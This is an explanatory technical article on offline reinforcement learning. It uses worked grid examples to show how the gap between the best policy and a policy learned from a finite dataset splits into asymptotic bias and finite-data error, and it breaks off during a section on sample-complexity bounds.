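# Offline reinforcement learning from a finite i.i.d. dataset: from data to policy, and how the return gap decomposes

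## What is given, and what does the learner produce?

Offline reinforcement learning is the problem of learning how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results. Reinforcement learning deals with sequential decisions, where each action brings an immediate reward and changes the situation the next action starts from. In the online form, a program called the agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts as it goes. In the offline form (called "batch" in older papers), the learner computes a rule for choosing actions from a dataset it is given, and cannot try any actions itself. Much of the theory concerns how far that rule falls short of the best possible one, and how much of that gap more data would remove.

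### A small task and its values

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

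*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example with eleven states and four actions: up, down, left and right. Nine of the states form a 3 × 3 grid, and the agent starts in the centre. Moves within the grid always succeed, and a move off the top or bottom leaves the agent where it was. A move off the left side always leads to a tenth state, where any action gives a reward of 0.6. A move off the right side leads to the eleventh state with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Any action in the eleventh state gives a reward of 1. After either reward, the agent returns to the centre. All other rewards are zero.

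A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards, with $r_k$, the reward $k$ steps away, multiplied by $\gamma^k$:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\ \big|\ s_0=s\,\big].$$

This expected sum is the policy's return. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expected sum when we start in state $s$, take any action $a$, and then follow $\pi$.

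With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in the centre, the policy "always left" receives a reward of 0.6 on the third step and every three steps after that, so its return is $0.6\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^3)\approx 1.793$. "Always right" receives a larger reward each time but needs six steps on average to reach it, and its return is about 1.419.

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy achieves from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest value when the first action is $a$. In a finite MDP, a single deterministic policy $\pi^*$ attains the maximum in every state by taking the action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$. In the centre of the grid, $Q^*$ is 1.793 for left and 1.629 for right. The value for right is higher than the 1.419 of "always right" because the agent has to make only one trip in that direction. Once at the right-hand edge, the best plan is to keep pushing until the reward of 1 arrives,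 and then always go left.

The standard way to compute $Q^*$ uses the Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$, which turns any function $K$ of state and action into another one:

$$(\mathcal{B}K)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\Big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}K(s',a')\Big).$$

$\mathcal{B}$ replaces a value function with the expected reward plus the discounted next-state value, assuming the next action is the one with the highest current value. On the grid, starting from $K=0$ everywhere, the first application gives the immediate rewards, 0.6 and 1 in the two rewarding states. The second carries them one step back, so moving left from the left-hand column is now worth $0.9\times0.6=0.54$, and moving right from the right-hand column is worth $0.9\times0.25\times1=0.225$. After the third, moving left from the centre is worth 0.486 and moving right is worth 0.2025. Applying $\mathcal{B}$ to any two bounded functions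 multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. Repeated application therefore converges to $Q^*$, the only function that $\mathcal{B}$ leaves unchanged. This procedure is called value iteration.

The arithmetic above used $T$ and $R$. The offline learner has a sample of what they produced, but it does not have $T$ and usually does not have $R$.

### When the record is all there is

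An online agent can collect the data it lacks. If it overrates an action, it will try the action and find out. François-Lavet and colleagues treat the core learning algorithms as essentially the same in both settings, except that an online agent influences what data it gets. Offline, an overrated action stays overrated because the learner can't collect another observation of it.

People accept that handicap mostly where the experiments would be done on other people. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) point out in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that letting an algorithm explore potentially harmful treatments would expose patients to risks that are unjustifiable outside a formal trial. They reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested the learned policy in a prospective human trial and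 two in a simulator. The other 45 used historical data for both training and evaluation.

Teaching has the same shape. In the description of tutoring software in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), the state is the student's state of learning, the action is the next problem type or mode of presentation, and the reward is a learning gain that arrives late. Live experiments on pupils are possible but constrained. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, add that online experiments are costly and that simulated students may fail to behave like real ones, so they learn from the logs of four large tutoring datasets. (Theirs is a contextual bandit, a simpler problem in which an action has no effect on later states.)

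Most of the well-known successes of reinforcement learning in games relied on simulation. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that simulation fails when the environment includes patients, students or users of a recommendation system, because nobody has an accurate simulator of them. Logs, however, accumulate during normal operation without anyone changing how decisions are made.

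### The dataset

The dataset $D$ consists of $N$ transition tuples $(s,a,r,s')$, each recording one step. The theory needs a precise account of where they come from. In the version that François-Lavet and colleagues use, each tuple arises independently in the same way:

$$(s,a)\sim\mu,\qquad s'\sim T(s,a,\cdot),\qquad r=R(s,a,s'),$$

where the data distribution $\mu$ is fixed and satisfies $\mu(s,a)>0$ for every state-action pair. That last condition is full support. Each clause excludes something that real datasets often contain.

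The independence assumption, which Jiang and Xie call a "standard simplification", excludes ordinary trajectories, in which the $s'$ of one tuple is the $s$ of the next. A fixed $\mu$ also excludes logs from a system whose behaviour changed as it learned.

Full support fails if the people or programs that generated the data never take some action in some state. For example, if a hospital never gives a certain drug to patients with kidney failure, then $\mu$ is zero on that state-action pair, and no number of records from that hospital will show what the drug does to those patients. A deterministic logging policy also fails the condition if there is more than one action.

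Full support is a property of $\mu$, so a particular dataset can still be missing some state-action pairs. The grid has 44 pairs. If $\mu$ is uniform and $N=44$, any given pair is missing from the dataset with probability $(43/44)^{44}\approx0.36$, so about 16 of the 44 will typically be absent. Full support also allows arbitrarily small positive probabilities, such as $\mu(s,a)=10^{-9}$. The condition only makes literal sense when states and actions are countable, since no distribution can give positive probability to every point of a continuum. For continuous states, one has to use densities.

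The clause about $s'$ requires that the recorded transitions follow the same law that the policy will meet in use. Preprocessing alone can violate this requirement in medical data. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled irregular hospital records into regular time intervals. When Frost and colleagues did the same to intensive-care records of insulin infusions, the apparent order of events flipped in over 70% of the cases where a glucose measurement and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell within one interval. The resulting tuples make a glucose spike look like a consequence of the extra insulin that was given in response to it. With more records binned the same way, the learner would estimate the wrong transitions more precisely. The clause also fails when doctors act on a symptom that the recorded state omits, because the next state then depends on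 something other than $s$ and $a$.

The rewards must measure what the policy is supposed to maximise, so a log of clicks is unsuitable if the aim is satisfied customers. The rewards can be random. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same dataset model but lets $r$ be random given $s$ and $a$, so the learner has to estimate its mean.

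$D_\infty$ denotes the limit as the number of tuples grows without bound. Under full support, the number of tuples for each pair $(s,a)$ also grows without bound, and the fraction of them that end in $s'$ converges to $T(s,a,s')$. No real dataset reaches this limit, but it lets us define the policy that an algorithm would return with unlimited data.

### From datasets to policies

Here, a learning algorithm is any map from a dataset $D$ to a policy $\pi_D$. Since $D$ is random, $\pi_D$ is random too, just as a supervised model's predictions vary with its training sample. Starting from random neural-network weights adds another source of randomness, which can be handled by fixing the seed or averaging over it. The map does not have to be sensible. An algorithm that returns "always left" whatever the data still qualifies, and it does very well in the grid when the agent starts in the centre.

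**The plug-in method.** This is the most direct map: estimate the MDP from observed frequencies, then solve the estimate as though it were the truth. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of tuples in $D$ that begin with the pair $(s,a)$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of those that end in $s'$. The estimated transition function is

$$\widehat{T}(s,a,s')=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)},$$

and the estimated reward $\hat r(s,a)$ is the average of the rewards recorded for the pair. Together with the known $\gamma$ these make up the empirical MDP. The algorithm computes the optimal $\widehat{Q}^*$ of that MDP and returns

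$$\pi_D(s)=\arg\max_{a}\widehat{Q}^*(s,a).$$

Any planning algorithm, including value iteration, can be used for the middle step, because the statistical work ends once the transitions are counted. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020) stress this convenience in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*. They assume the rewards are known because learning them takes little data compared with learning the transitions. Jiang and Xie call this model-based approach by its older name, certainty equivalence.

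The formula is undefined when $N(s,a)=0$. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, and Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by assuming a sampler that supplies exactly $n$ next states for every state-action pair, so that $N=n|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$. In a dataset drawn from $\mu$, the counts are random and some may be zero, so the algorithm must specify what estimate to use for those pairs. In the one-state case, for instance, Rashidinejad and colleagues set the estimated reward of an untried action to zero.

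In the grid, $\pi_D$ can depend on chance in the sampling. Suppose two datasets, drawn from the same $\mu$ and the same task, each contain one tuple for every state-action pair. In the first, the single attempt to leave the grid from the middle of the right-hand column succeeded, and the attempts from the two corners failed. The empirical MDP then has a route that reaches the reward of 1 with certainty in three steps, so the plug-in policy goes right. In the second, all three attempts failed, so the empirical MDP has no route to that reward and the policy goes left.

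**Fitted Q-iteration (FQI).** Counting is hopeless when there are so many states that most never occur twice. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, skip the transition model and approximate value iteration by a sequence of regressions. Choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions of state and action, such as regression trees or neural networks, and set $\widehat{Q}_0=0$. At iteration $k$, compute a target for each tuple $i$ in the dataset:

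$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\widehat{Q}_{k-1}(s'_i,a').$$

Then fit a function that predicts the targets from the state-action pairs, usually by least squares:

$$\widehat{Q}_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

After $K$ iterations, the learner returns the greedy policy $\pi_D(s)=\arg\max_a\widehat{Q}_K(s,a)$. Only the regression targets change between iterations; the inputs stay the same.

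Regression is appropriate because $y_i$ is a noisy observation of the Bellman operator's output, and least squares estimates means. In the grid, if $\widehat{Q}_1$ is correct, the second-iteration target for "right" at the right-hand edge is 0.9 when the move succeeds and 0 when it fails. Its mean is 0.225, which matches the operator's output above. Ernst and colleagues made no assumption about how the tuples were generated, so FQI can run on trajectories or any other collection of transitions. The dataset model matters only for proving something about the result.

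If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible function, the regression sets the value of each state-action pair to the average of its targets. This is one application of the empirical MDP's Bellman operator, so with enough iterations and the same convention for unseen pairs, FQI arrives at a plug-in policy. Jiang and Xie note the same equivalence for the version of the algorithm that evaluates a given policy. With a smaller $\mathcal{F}$, a tuple from one state also shifts the estimates for other states, including states that are not in the dataset. Whether it shifts them toward the correct values depends on $\mathcal{F}$.

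**Policy search with importance-weighted returns.** Peshkin and Shelton's method in *Learning from Scarce Experience* needs whole trajectories and the logging policy's action probabilities. To evaluate a candidate policy, it weights each recorded return by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the candidate to its probability under the logging policy. The unknown transition probabilities cancel from this ratio, leaving only the two policies' probabilities of the recorded actions. The method outputs the candidate with the highest weighted average return.

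### The quantity to explain

Any such map can be judged by the same yardstick, the expected gap between the best return and the return of the learned policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi_D}(s)\right].$$

The expectation is over datasets of $N$ tuples, and $s$ is the policy's starting state. Rashidinejad and colleagues also average over a distribution of starting states, which changes nothing essential. The gap is never negative, because no policy has a value above $V^*$ in any state. Some papers, including those by Agarwal and colleagues and by Zurek and Chen, bound the gap with high probability over datasets instead of on average.

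$V^{\pi_D}$ is the value of the learned policy in the real MDP, which can be far from the value the algorithm computed. With the lucky dataset above, the value of going right from the centre is $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^3)\approx2.989$ in the empirical MDP. The same policy's value in the real grid is 1.419, which is 0.375 below $V^*$. With the unlucky dataset, where every attempt on the right failed, the learned policy goes left and the gap is zero. The expectation weights the gap for each possible dataset by that dataset's probability, and it includes both losses that unlimited data would remove and any that would remain.

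## How does the gap to the best policy split into two terms?

To separate the losses that more data would remove from those that would remain, François-Lavet and colleagues place a third policy between the best one and the learned one. This is $\pi_{D_\infty}$, the policy that the same algorithm would return with unlimited data. Subtract its value inside the expectation and add it back. The gap for any one dataset then becomes the sum of two differences, one between the best policy and the limit policy and one between the limit policy and the learned policy. The first difference is the same for every dataset, so it needs no expectation:

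$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi_D}(s)\right]=\underbrace{V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi_{D_\infty}}(s)}_{\text{asymptotic bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[V^{\pi_{D_\infty}}(s)-V^{\pi_D}(s)\right]}_{\text{finite-data error}}.$$

The asymptotic bias is the gap in return between the best policy and the policy the algorithm learns from unlimited data. The finite-data error is the average gap in return between that learned policy and one learned from $N$ tuples. François-Lavet and colleagues also call this error overfitting.

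This derivation uses no property of MDPs. The equation would hold with any fixed policy as the intermediate one, even "always up", though that choice would be useless. The limit policy is a good choice because, for a well-behaved algorithm, the second term shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, leaving only the first.

The split first appeared in work on tasks where the learner cannot see the full state. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (2017, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2019), François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues summarize the history of observations, treat the summary as the state, and apply the plug-in method. Their learner may also plan with a training discount factor below the true $\gamma$. In their version of the equation, the bias depends on the summary, the training discount factor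 and the policy that collected the data. The other term depends on these and on the number and length of the recorded trajectories.

### The grid with one sample per pair

The grid task from the previous section gives a numerical example of both terms. François-Lavet and colleagues consider a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)V^\pi$ approaches the policy's long-run average reward, so we can compare policies by reward per step and express the gap and both its terms in the same units.

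The best policy is to go left, which earns 0.6 every three steps, or 0.2 per step. Going right earns 1 every six steps on average, four of them spent trying to get out, so it earns $1/6\approx0.167$ per step. Leaving through a corner on the right takes one more move, which lowers this to $1/7\approx0.143$.

In the datasets with exactly one tuple per state-action pair, the plug-in method assigns an exit a success probability of 1 after a single success. Only the attempts to leave from the three right-hand cells matter, and each had a 0.25 probability of success.

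If the attempt from the middle cell succeeded, which happens in a quarter of datasets, going right earns 1 every three steps in the empirical MDP. The learner therefore goes right, but it actually earns 1/6 per step, a loss of 0.033. If the middle attempt failed but at least one corner attempt succeeded, which has probability $0.75\times(1-0.75^2)\approx0.328$, going to the corner earns 1 every four steps in the empirical MDP. That is still more than the 0.2 per step from going left, so the learner goes to the corner and actually earns 1/7 per step, a loss of 0.057. In the remaining datasets all three attempts failed, and the learner goes left and loses nothing.

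The learner therefore goes right in $1-0.75^3\approx58\%$ of datasets, the figure that François-Lavet and colleagues give. Its average loss is

$$0.25\times0.0333+0.328\times0.0571\approx0.027$$

per step, or about 14% of what the best policy earns.

All of this loss is finite-data error, and the asymptotic bias is zero. With unlimited data, the observed success frequency equals 0.25 at every exit, so the plug-in method computes the true rewards per step and goes left.

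The error shrinks quickly with more samples. Let $\hat p$ be the success frequency at an exit. The learner prefers the middle exit to the left-hand route if $2+1/\hat p<5$, that is, if $\hat p>1/3$. For a corner the condition is $3+1/\hat p<5$, or $\hat p>1/2$. With ten samples per pair and ties broken to the left, at least one exit passes its threshold in about 25% of datasets. With a hundred samples per pair, this happens in about 3% of datasets, and nearly all of those mistakes involve the middle exit, because a corner would need more than 50 successes but only 25 are expected.

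### When less data gives a better policy

The asymptotic bias cannot be negative, because no policy has a value above $V^*$, but the finite-data error may be negative, because $\pi_{D_\infty}$ need not be the best policy.

We can get a negative value by changing both the grid and the algorithm. In the new grid, attempts to leave on the right succeed half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Going right now takes four steps on average and earns 0.25 per step, which makes it the best policy, since going left still earns 0.2. The learner now plans with a training discount factor of 0.3, but we still judge it by reward per step. Training with a lower discount factor than the true one is a common way to limit the damage from a poorly estimated model. A factor of 0.3 is extreme, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

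At a discount of 0.3, each step of delay removes 70% of a reward's value. With unlimited data, the learner computes that left is worth

$$\frac{0.6\times0.3^2}{1-0.3^3}\approx0.0555$$

from the centre, and that right is worth about 0.0538. The margin is small, but it settles the matter: the limit policy goes left. The asymptotic bias is $0.25-0.20=0.05$.

If the same learner has only one sample per pair, the attempt from the middle cell succeeds in half of all datasets. The empirical MDP then contains a three-step route that appears certain to reach a reward of 1. This route is worth 0.0925 at the training discount, so the learner goes right. In the other half, the attempt fails and the learner goes left, even if a corner exit looks certain, because one extra step of delay lowers that exit's value to 0.027. Going right earns 0.25 per step and going left earns 0.20, so the learner averages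 $0.5\times0.25+0.5\times0.20=0.225$. With unlimited data it would earn only 0.20, so the finite-data error is $0.20-0.225=-0.025$.

The total gap is $0.05-0.025=0.025$, half the asymptotic bias, so the bias is not a lower bound on the total gap.

The low discount factor makes the learner undervalue the right-hand route, while a lucky sample makes it overvalue the same route. In half of the datasets, the overvaluation is larger. More data removes the error from lucky samples but does not correct the undervaluation.

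| Samples per pair | 25% grid: mean reward per step | 25% grid: finite-data error | 50% grid, training discount 0.3: mean reward per step | 50% grid, training discount 0.3: finite-data error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.027 | 0.225 | −0.025 |
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.009 | 0.219 | −0.019 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.219 | −0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.205 | −0.005 |
| Unlimited | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |

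The total gap is never below zero, so the second term, the finite-data error, is never below minus the asymptotic bias. An algorithm with zero bias therefore cannot have a negative finite-data error, because it achieves the best possible return with unlimited data.

### What the split shares with supervised learning

Supervised learning, where the task is to predict an output from an input, has an older decomposition that looks much the same. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, judge a prediction function $f$ by its expected loss on new examples. Call this loss $R(f)$. Let $f^*$ be the best possible function, $f^*_\mathcal{F}$ the best function in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$, and $f_n$ the function in $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest average loss on $n$ training examples. Then

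$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(f_n)-R(f^*)\right]=\underbrace{R(f^*_\mathcal{F})-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R(f_n)-R(f^*_\mathcal{F})\right]}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error comes from restricting the choice to $\mathcal{F}$, and the estimation error comes from choosing within $\mathcal{F}$ using a finite sample. If the optimisation stops early and returns some $\tilde f_n$ instead of the exact minimiser $f_n$, there is a third term, the optimisation error $\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)]$.

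The two decompositions use different reference points. Bottou and Bousquet compare with the best function in the class, $f^*_\mathcal{F}$. Since $f_n$ is also in the class, it cannot do better than $f^*_\mathcal{F}$, so the estimation error cannot be negative. François-Lavet and colleagues compare with the policy that the algorithm approaches, even if that policy is poor.

The two reference points usually coincide for a supervised learner that minimises the same loss used to evaluate it. As the sample grows, average training loss approaches expected loss for every function in a class of limited capacity, so the learner approaches the best function in the class. Most offline reinforcement learning algorithms lack this property. They fit a model or a value function and then act greedily on it, rather than searching for the policy with the highest return, and the best fit may not give the best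 policy.

Optimisation error also has no term of its own in the reinforcement learning split. If fitted Q-iteration on the grid is stopped after two iterations, reward information has spread only one step back from the states that give rewards. Every action in the centre therefore still has an estimated value of zero, and more data would not change this. The loss from stopping early would count as asymptotic bias here, but in other cases part of it could count as finite-data error.

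The finite-data error can also be negative in supervised learning, when the learner optimises something other than the measure it is judged by. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, describe "dipping", where expected performance is best at some finite sample size and then gets permanently worse. In the most extreme example they cite, linear classifiers trained on convex stand-ins for the error rate converge to the worst classifier available, with an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) adds that a consistent learner, one that becomes optimal with unlimited data, cannot dip. This is the supervised counterpart of the rule that zero bias excludes a negative finite-data error.

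It is less clear how often this happens outside constructed examples. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes curated benchmark datasets on which more data did not improve performance. On some of these datasets, the error rises only temporarily and eventually falls again with more data.

Loog and Viering consider dipping to require both a class that does not contain the right answer and a training objective that differs from the evaluation measure. The 50% grid meets only the second condition, because the plug-in method can represent the grid exactly and can return any policy in it. A different discount factor is enough on its own to cause dipping, because it changes which policy is optimal even when the model is perfect.

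Asymptotic bias in the reinforcement learning split also differs from the bias in the bias–variance decomposition of squared prediction error. Asymptotic bias concerns a single policy, the one learned in the limit of infinite data, and involves no averaging over datasets. In the bias–variance decomposition, bias is the squared distance between the best prediction and the average prediction over many training sets of the same size. Variance is the average squared distance of individual predictions from that average, so it can't be negative. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) shows that this kind of bias also differs from approximation error. In its experiment with regression trees, the bias falls to zero as the trees get deeper while the approximation error stays positive, because the average of many trees can fit better than any single tree in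 the class.

François-Lavet and colleagues introduce "overfitting" in the supervised setting as another name for the variance term. The name suits the first grid, where relying on a fluke in the data lowers the learner's return, but in the second grid relying on the same kind of fluke raises it.

### Two sources of asymptotic bias

A positive asymptotic bias can mean that the algorithm has no way to express a good policy. It can also mean that the algorithm could express one and settles on another. The remedies differ, so it is worth splitting the term again. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the algorithm can return, and $\pi_\Pi$ the one with the highest value from the starting state. Then

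$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi_{D_\infty}}(s)=\underbrace{V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi_\Pi}(s)}_{\text{loss of the best policy in the class}}+\underbrace{V^{\pi_\Pi}(s)-V^{\pi_{D_\infty}}(s)}_{\text{loss from converging to a worse one}}.$$

Both terms are nonnegative if the limit policy is in $\Pi$. An unrestricted MDP has one policy that is best from every state, but the best policy in a restricted class may depend on the starting state.

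The two parts are easy to confuse. The 2017 paper by François-Lavet and colleagues describes the bias in its introduction as the gap between optimal policies and the best policies in the class, which is only the first part. But its equation subtracts the value of the limit policy from the optimal value, so it includes both parts. The two definitions agree if the algorithm converges to the best policy it can express. They disagree in the 50% grid, where "right" is in the class, so the first part is zero and the whole bias of 0.05 comes from converging to "left".

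*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier) gives an example where both parts are positive. Four states stand in a row, and each episode starts in the first. Action $a_2$ moves one state along, except in the fourth state, where it gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Action $a_1$ ends the episode with no reward, except in the first state, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of leading to the fourth state instead of ending the episode. There is no discounting. The best policy takes $a_2$ everywhere and has a return of 2.

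The learner, however, must describe all the values with two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The estimated value of $a_2$ is $0.8\theta_1$ in the second state and $-\theta_1$ in the third, while that of $a_1$ is zero in both. A greedy policy takes $a_2$ in the second state only if $\theta_1$ is positive, and in the third only if $\theta_1$ is negative, so it can never walk the whole row. The best such policy takes $a_1$ at the start and $a_2$ if it lands in the fourth state, which earns $0.3+0.1\times2=0.5$.

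Q-learning, which adjusts the weights a little after every transition, does not find even that policy. It converges to $\theta_1\approx-0.235$ and $\theta_2\approx0.279$. In the fourth state, these weights give $a_1$ a value of 0.279 and $a_2$ a value of 0.235, although the reward there is 0 for $a_1$ and 2 for $a_2$. The learned policy therefore picks $a_1$, and its return is 0.3. Of the asymptotic bias of 1.7, 1.5 comes from the limits of the class and 0.2 from converging to the wrong member of it.

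Lu and colleagues run Q-learning online, but their example also applies to a fixed dataset. Their figures correspond to data collected by a policy that takes each action half the time in every state, whatever the current weights, so the data distribution never changes and every state-action pair has positive probability. Fitted Q-iteration, started from zero and run on unlimited data from that distribution, converges to the same two weights.

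Lu and colleagues trace the loss of 0.2 to what they call delusional bias. The update for each state assumes the best action at the next state, even if no single policy in the class can make all those choices. In this example, the update for $a_2$ in the second state assumes $a_2$ in the third, but no expressible policy takes both. When they leave out the updates that depend on the inconsistent choice, Q-learning finds the policy worth 0.5. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a correction that needs less computation. It penalises such inconsistencies during regression, and it raised scores in a variety of Atari games. That suggests the second part of the bias is sometimes large enough to matter in practice, though game scores also reflect every other source of error.

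Small simulated tasks allow a cleaner separation. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) ran fitted Q-iteration on eight such tasks with exact targets for every state-action pair, which removes sampling error. They compared the function it converged to with the closest approximation to $Q^*$ that the same network could represent. The gap was often significant for small networks, while approximation caused few problems for large ones. However, they measured this gap in value estimates, and a poor estimate of $Q^*$ can still rank the actions correctly.

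Theoretical work often splits the gap at a different point. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, study problems where each action is a whole curve or map, such as the pattern of radiation intensity in cancer therapy. They set aside the loss from restricting the learner to sufficiently smooth policies and bound the remaining gap between the best such policy and the learned one. Their bound includes errors in the fitted values, errors in choosing a policy from those values, and the effect of stopping after finitely many iterations.

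This split is closer to Bottou and Bousquet's. Its second term can't be negative if the learned policy is in the class. But that term combines the finite-data error with any loss from converging to a worse policy, so it may not vanish as the dataset grows. One has to choose between a second term that is never negative and one that vanishes with more data.

### When there is no single limit policy

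We have assumed so far that $\pi_{D_\infty}$ exists and is unique. Bottou and Bousquet make the corresponding assumption about their minimisers "for simplicity". In reinforcement learning, the assumption can fail in several ways.

Ties are the simplest case. If two actions have equal estimated values in the limit, the action with the higher estimate will vary from one finite dataset to another, however large the datasets are. This is harmless for a plug-in learner with the true discount factor, since actions that tie in the true MDP are equally good. It does harm when the training objective differs from the real one.

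In the grid with a training discount of 0.3, left and right tie under that discount when the success chance on the right is about 51.9%, but right earns 0.255 per step and left earns 0.2. In a large dataset the observed success frequency is above the true one about half the time, so the learner goes right in about half of all datasets and averages 0.227. If the tie rule favours left, the asymptotic bias is 0.055 and the finite-data error tends to −0.027. If it favours right, the bias is zero and the error tends to +0.027. The error doesn't tend to zero under either rule. Defining the bias as the gap between $V^*$ and the limit of the average return avoids this problem, because that limit is 0.227 under both rules.

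Algorithms that fit a value function face a harder problem. They try to solve the projected Bellman equation, which requires a function in the class that stays the same after applying the Bellman operator and then taking the best fit within the class. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that with a fixed data-collecting policy this equation may have no solution or several, even with a single adjustable weight. They also construct an example with two solutions where the class contains the true $Q^*$. In a simulation of that example, ten runs of Q-learning started from the same weights, and nine converged to one solution while the tenth approached another. The data in the example came from a policy that followed the current estimates, so the example belongs to online learning, but the result for a fixed policy applies directly to a fixed data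 distribution.

Some algorithms never converge. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) cites Gordon's 1996 finding that Sarsa, an online method, can oscillate forever between policies. Fitted values can also grow without bound, although Fu and colleagues saw this in only 0.9% of their experiments.

Fitted Q-iteration can avoid most of this if we fix the number of iterations $K$ before letting the data grow. Each of the $K$ regressions then approaches a definite function, so a limit policy exists (apart from ties) even if further iterations would cycle or diverge. However, the asymptotic bias then depends on $K$. For example, if the iterations alternate between two functions, the bias depends on whether $K$ is even or odd.

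If training starts from random weights, we also need a convention for how the split treats the random seed. Runs with different seeds can end at different policies even on the same unlimited data, and with neural networks they often do. If we fix the seed, the split applies only to that seed. If we average over seeds, differences between runs that persist with unlimited data add to the asymptotic bias whenever some runs end at a worse policy than the best one.

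## How fast does the finite-data error shrink when states can be counted?

The plug-in method has no asymptotic bias on a finite MDP with full support if it plans with the true discount factor. Its gap to the best policy is then entirely finite-data error, so any bound on the gap also bounds that error.

To see why the bias is zero, write $S$ and $A$ for the numbers of states and actions, and suppose that the learner knows the rewards. Let $e$ be the largest mistake, over all state-action pairs, that the estimated transitions make in predicting the average optimal value of the next state:

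$$e=\max_{s,a}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\widehat T(s,a,s')-T(s,a,s')\big)V^*(s')\Big|.$$

Under full support the observed frequencies converge to the true probabilities, so $e$ goes to zero as the dataset grows. Applying the Bellman operator once to $Q^*$, with estimated transitions in place of true ones, moves it by at most $\gamma e$. Further applications move it less and less, because each one shrinks differences by a factor of $\gamma$. The optimal values of the empirical MDP therefore satisfy

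$$\max_{s,a}\big|\widehat Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\big|\le \gamma e+\gamma^2e+\cdots=\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With finitely many states, there is a smallest positive difference $\Delta$ between the value of the best action in a state and that of the next best. On the grid with $\gamma=0.9$, $\Delta$ is about 0.165, which is how much more left is worth than right in the middle column. Once every estimated action value is off by less than $\Delta/2$, the learner ranks an optimal action first in every state, so its policy is exactly optimal, even if some actions tie for best.

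### Two evaluation errors

With less data the learner can still choose badly. Write $\widehat V^\pi$ for the value of a policy in the empirical MDP. Subtracting and adding two such values splits the loss into three parts:

$$V^*-V^{\pi_D}=\underbrace{V^*-\widehat V^{\pi^*}}_{\text{error in evaluating }\pi^*}+\underbrace{\widehat V^{\pi^*}-\widehat V^{\pi_D}}_{\text{never positive}}+\underbrace{\widehat V^{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_D}}_{\text{error in evaluating }\pi_D}.$$

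The middle part is never positive because $\pi_D$ is the best policy in the empirical MDP. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the two evaluation errors.

In the lucky dataset from the grid, the single attempt to leave from the middle of the right-hand column succeeded. $\pi^*$ takes the left-hand route, which involves no chance, so its value in the empirical MDP is correct, at 1.793. The route to the right has a value of 2.989 in the empirical MDP, but its true value is 1.419. The three parts are 0, −1.196 and 1.570, which add up to the loss of 0.375, apart from rounding.

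The error in evaluating $\pi_D$ is harder to control. The learner picks $\pi_D$ because its estimated value is high, so it tends to pick policies whose estimates from the sample are too high.

### A simple bound and its powers of the horizon

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the dataset holds exactly $n$ next states for every state-action pair. Values then lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. This upper bound is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. For $\gamma=0.9$ it is 10.

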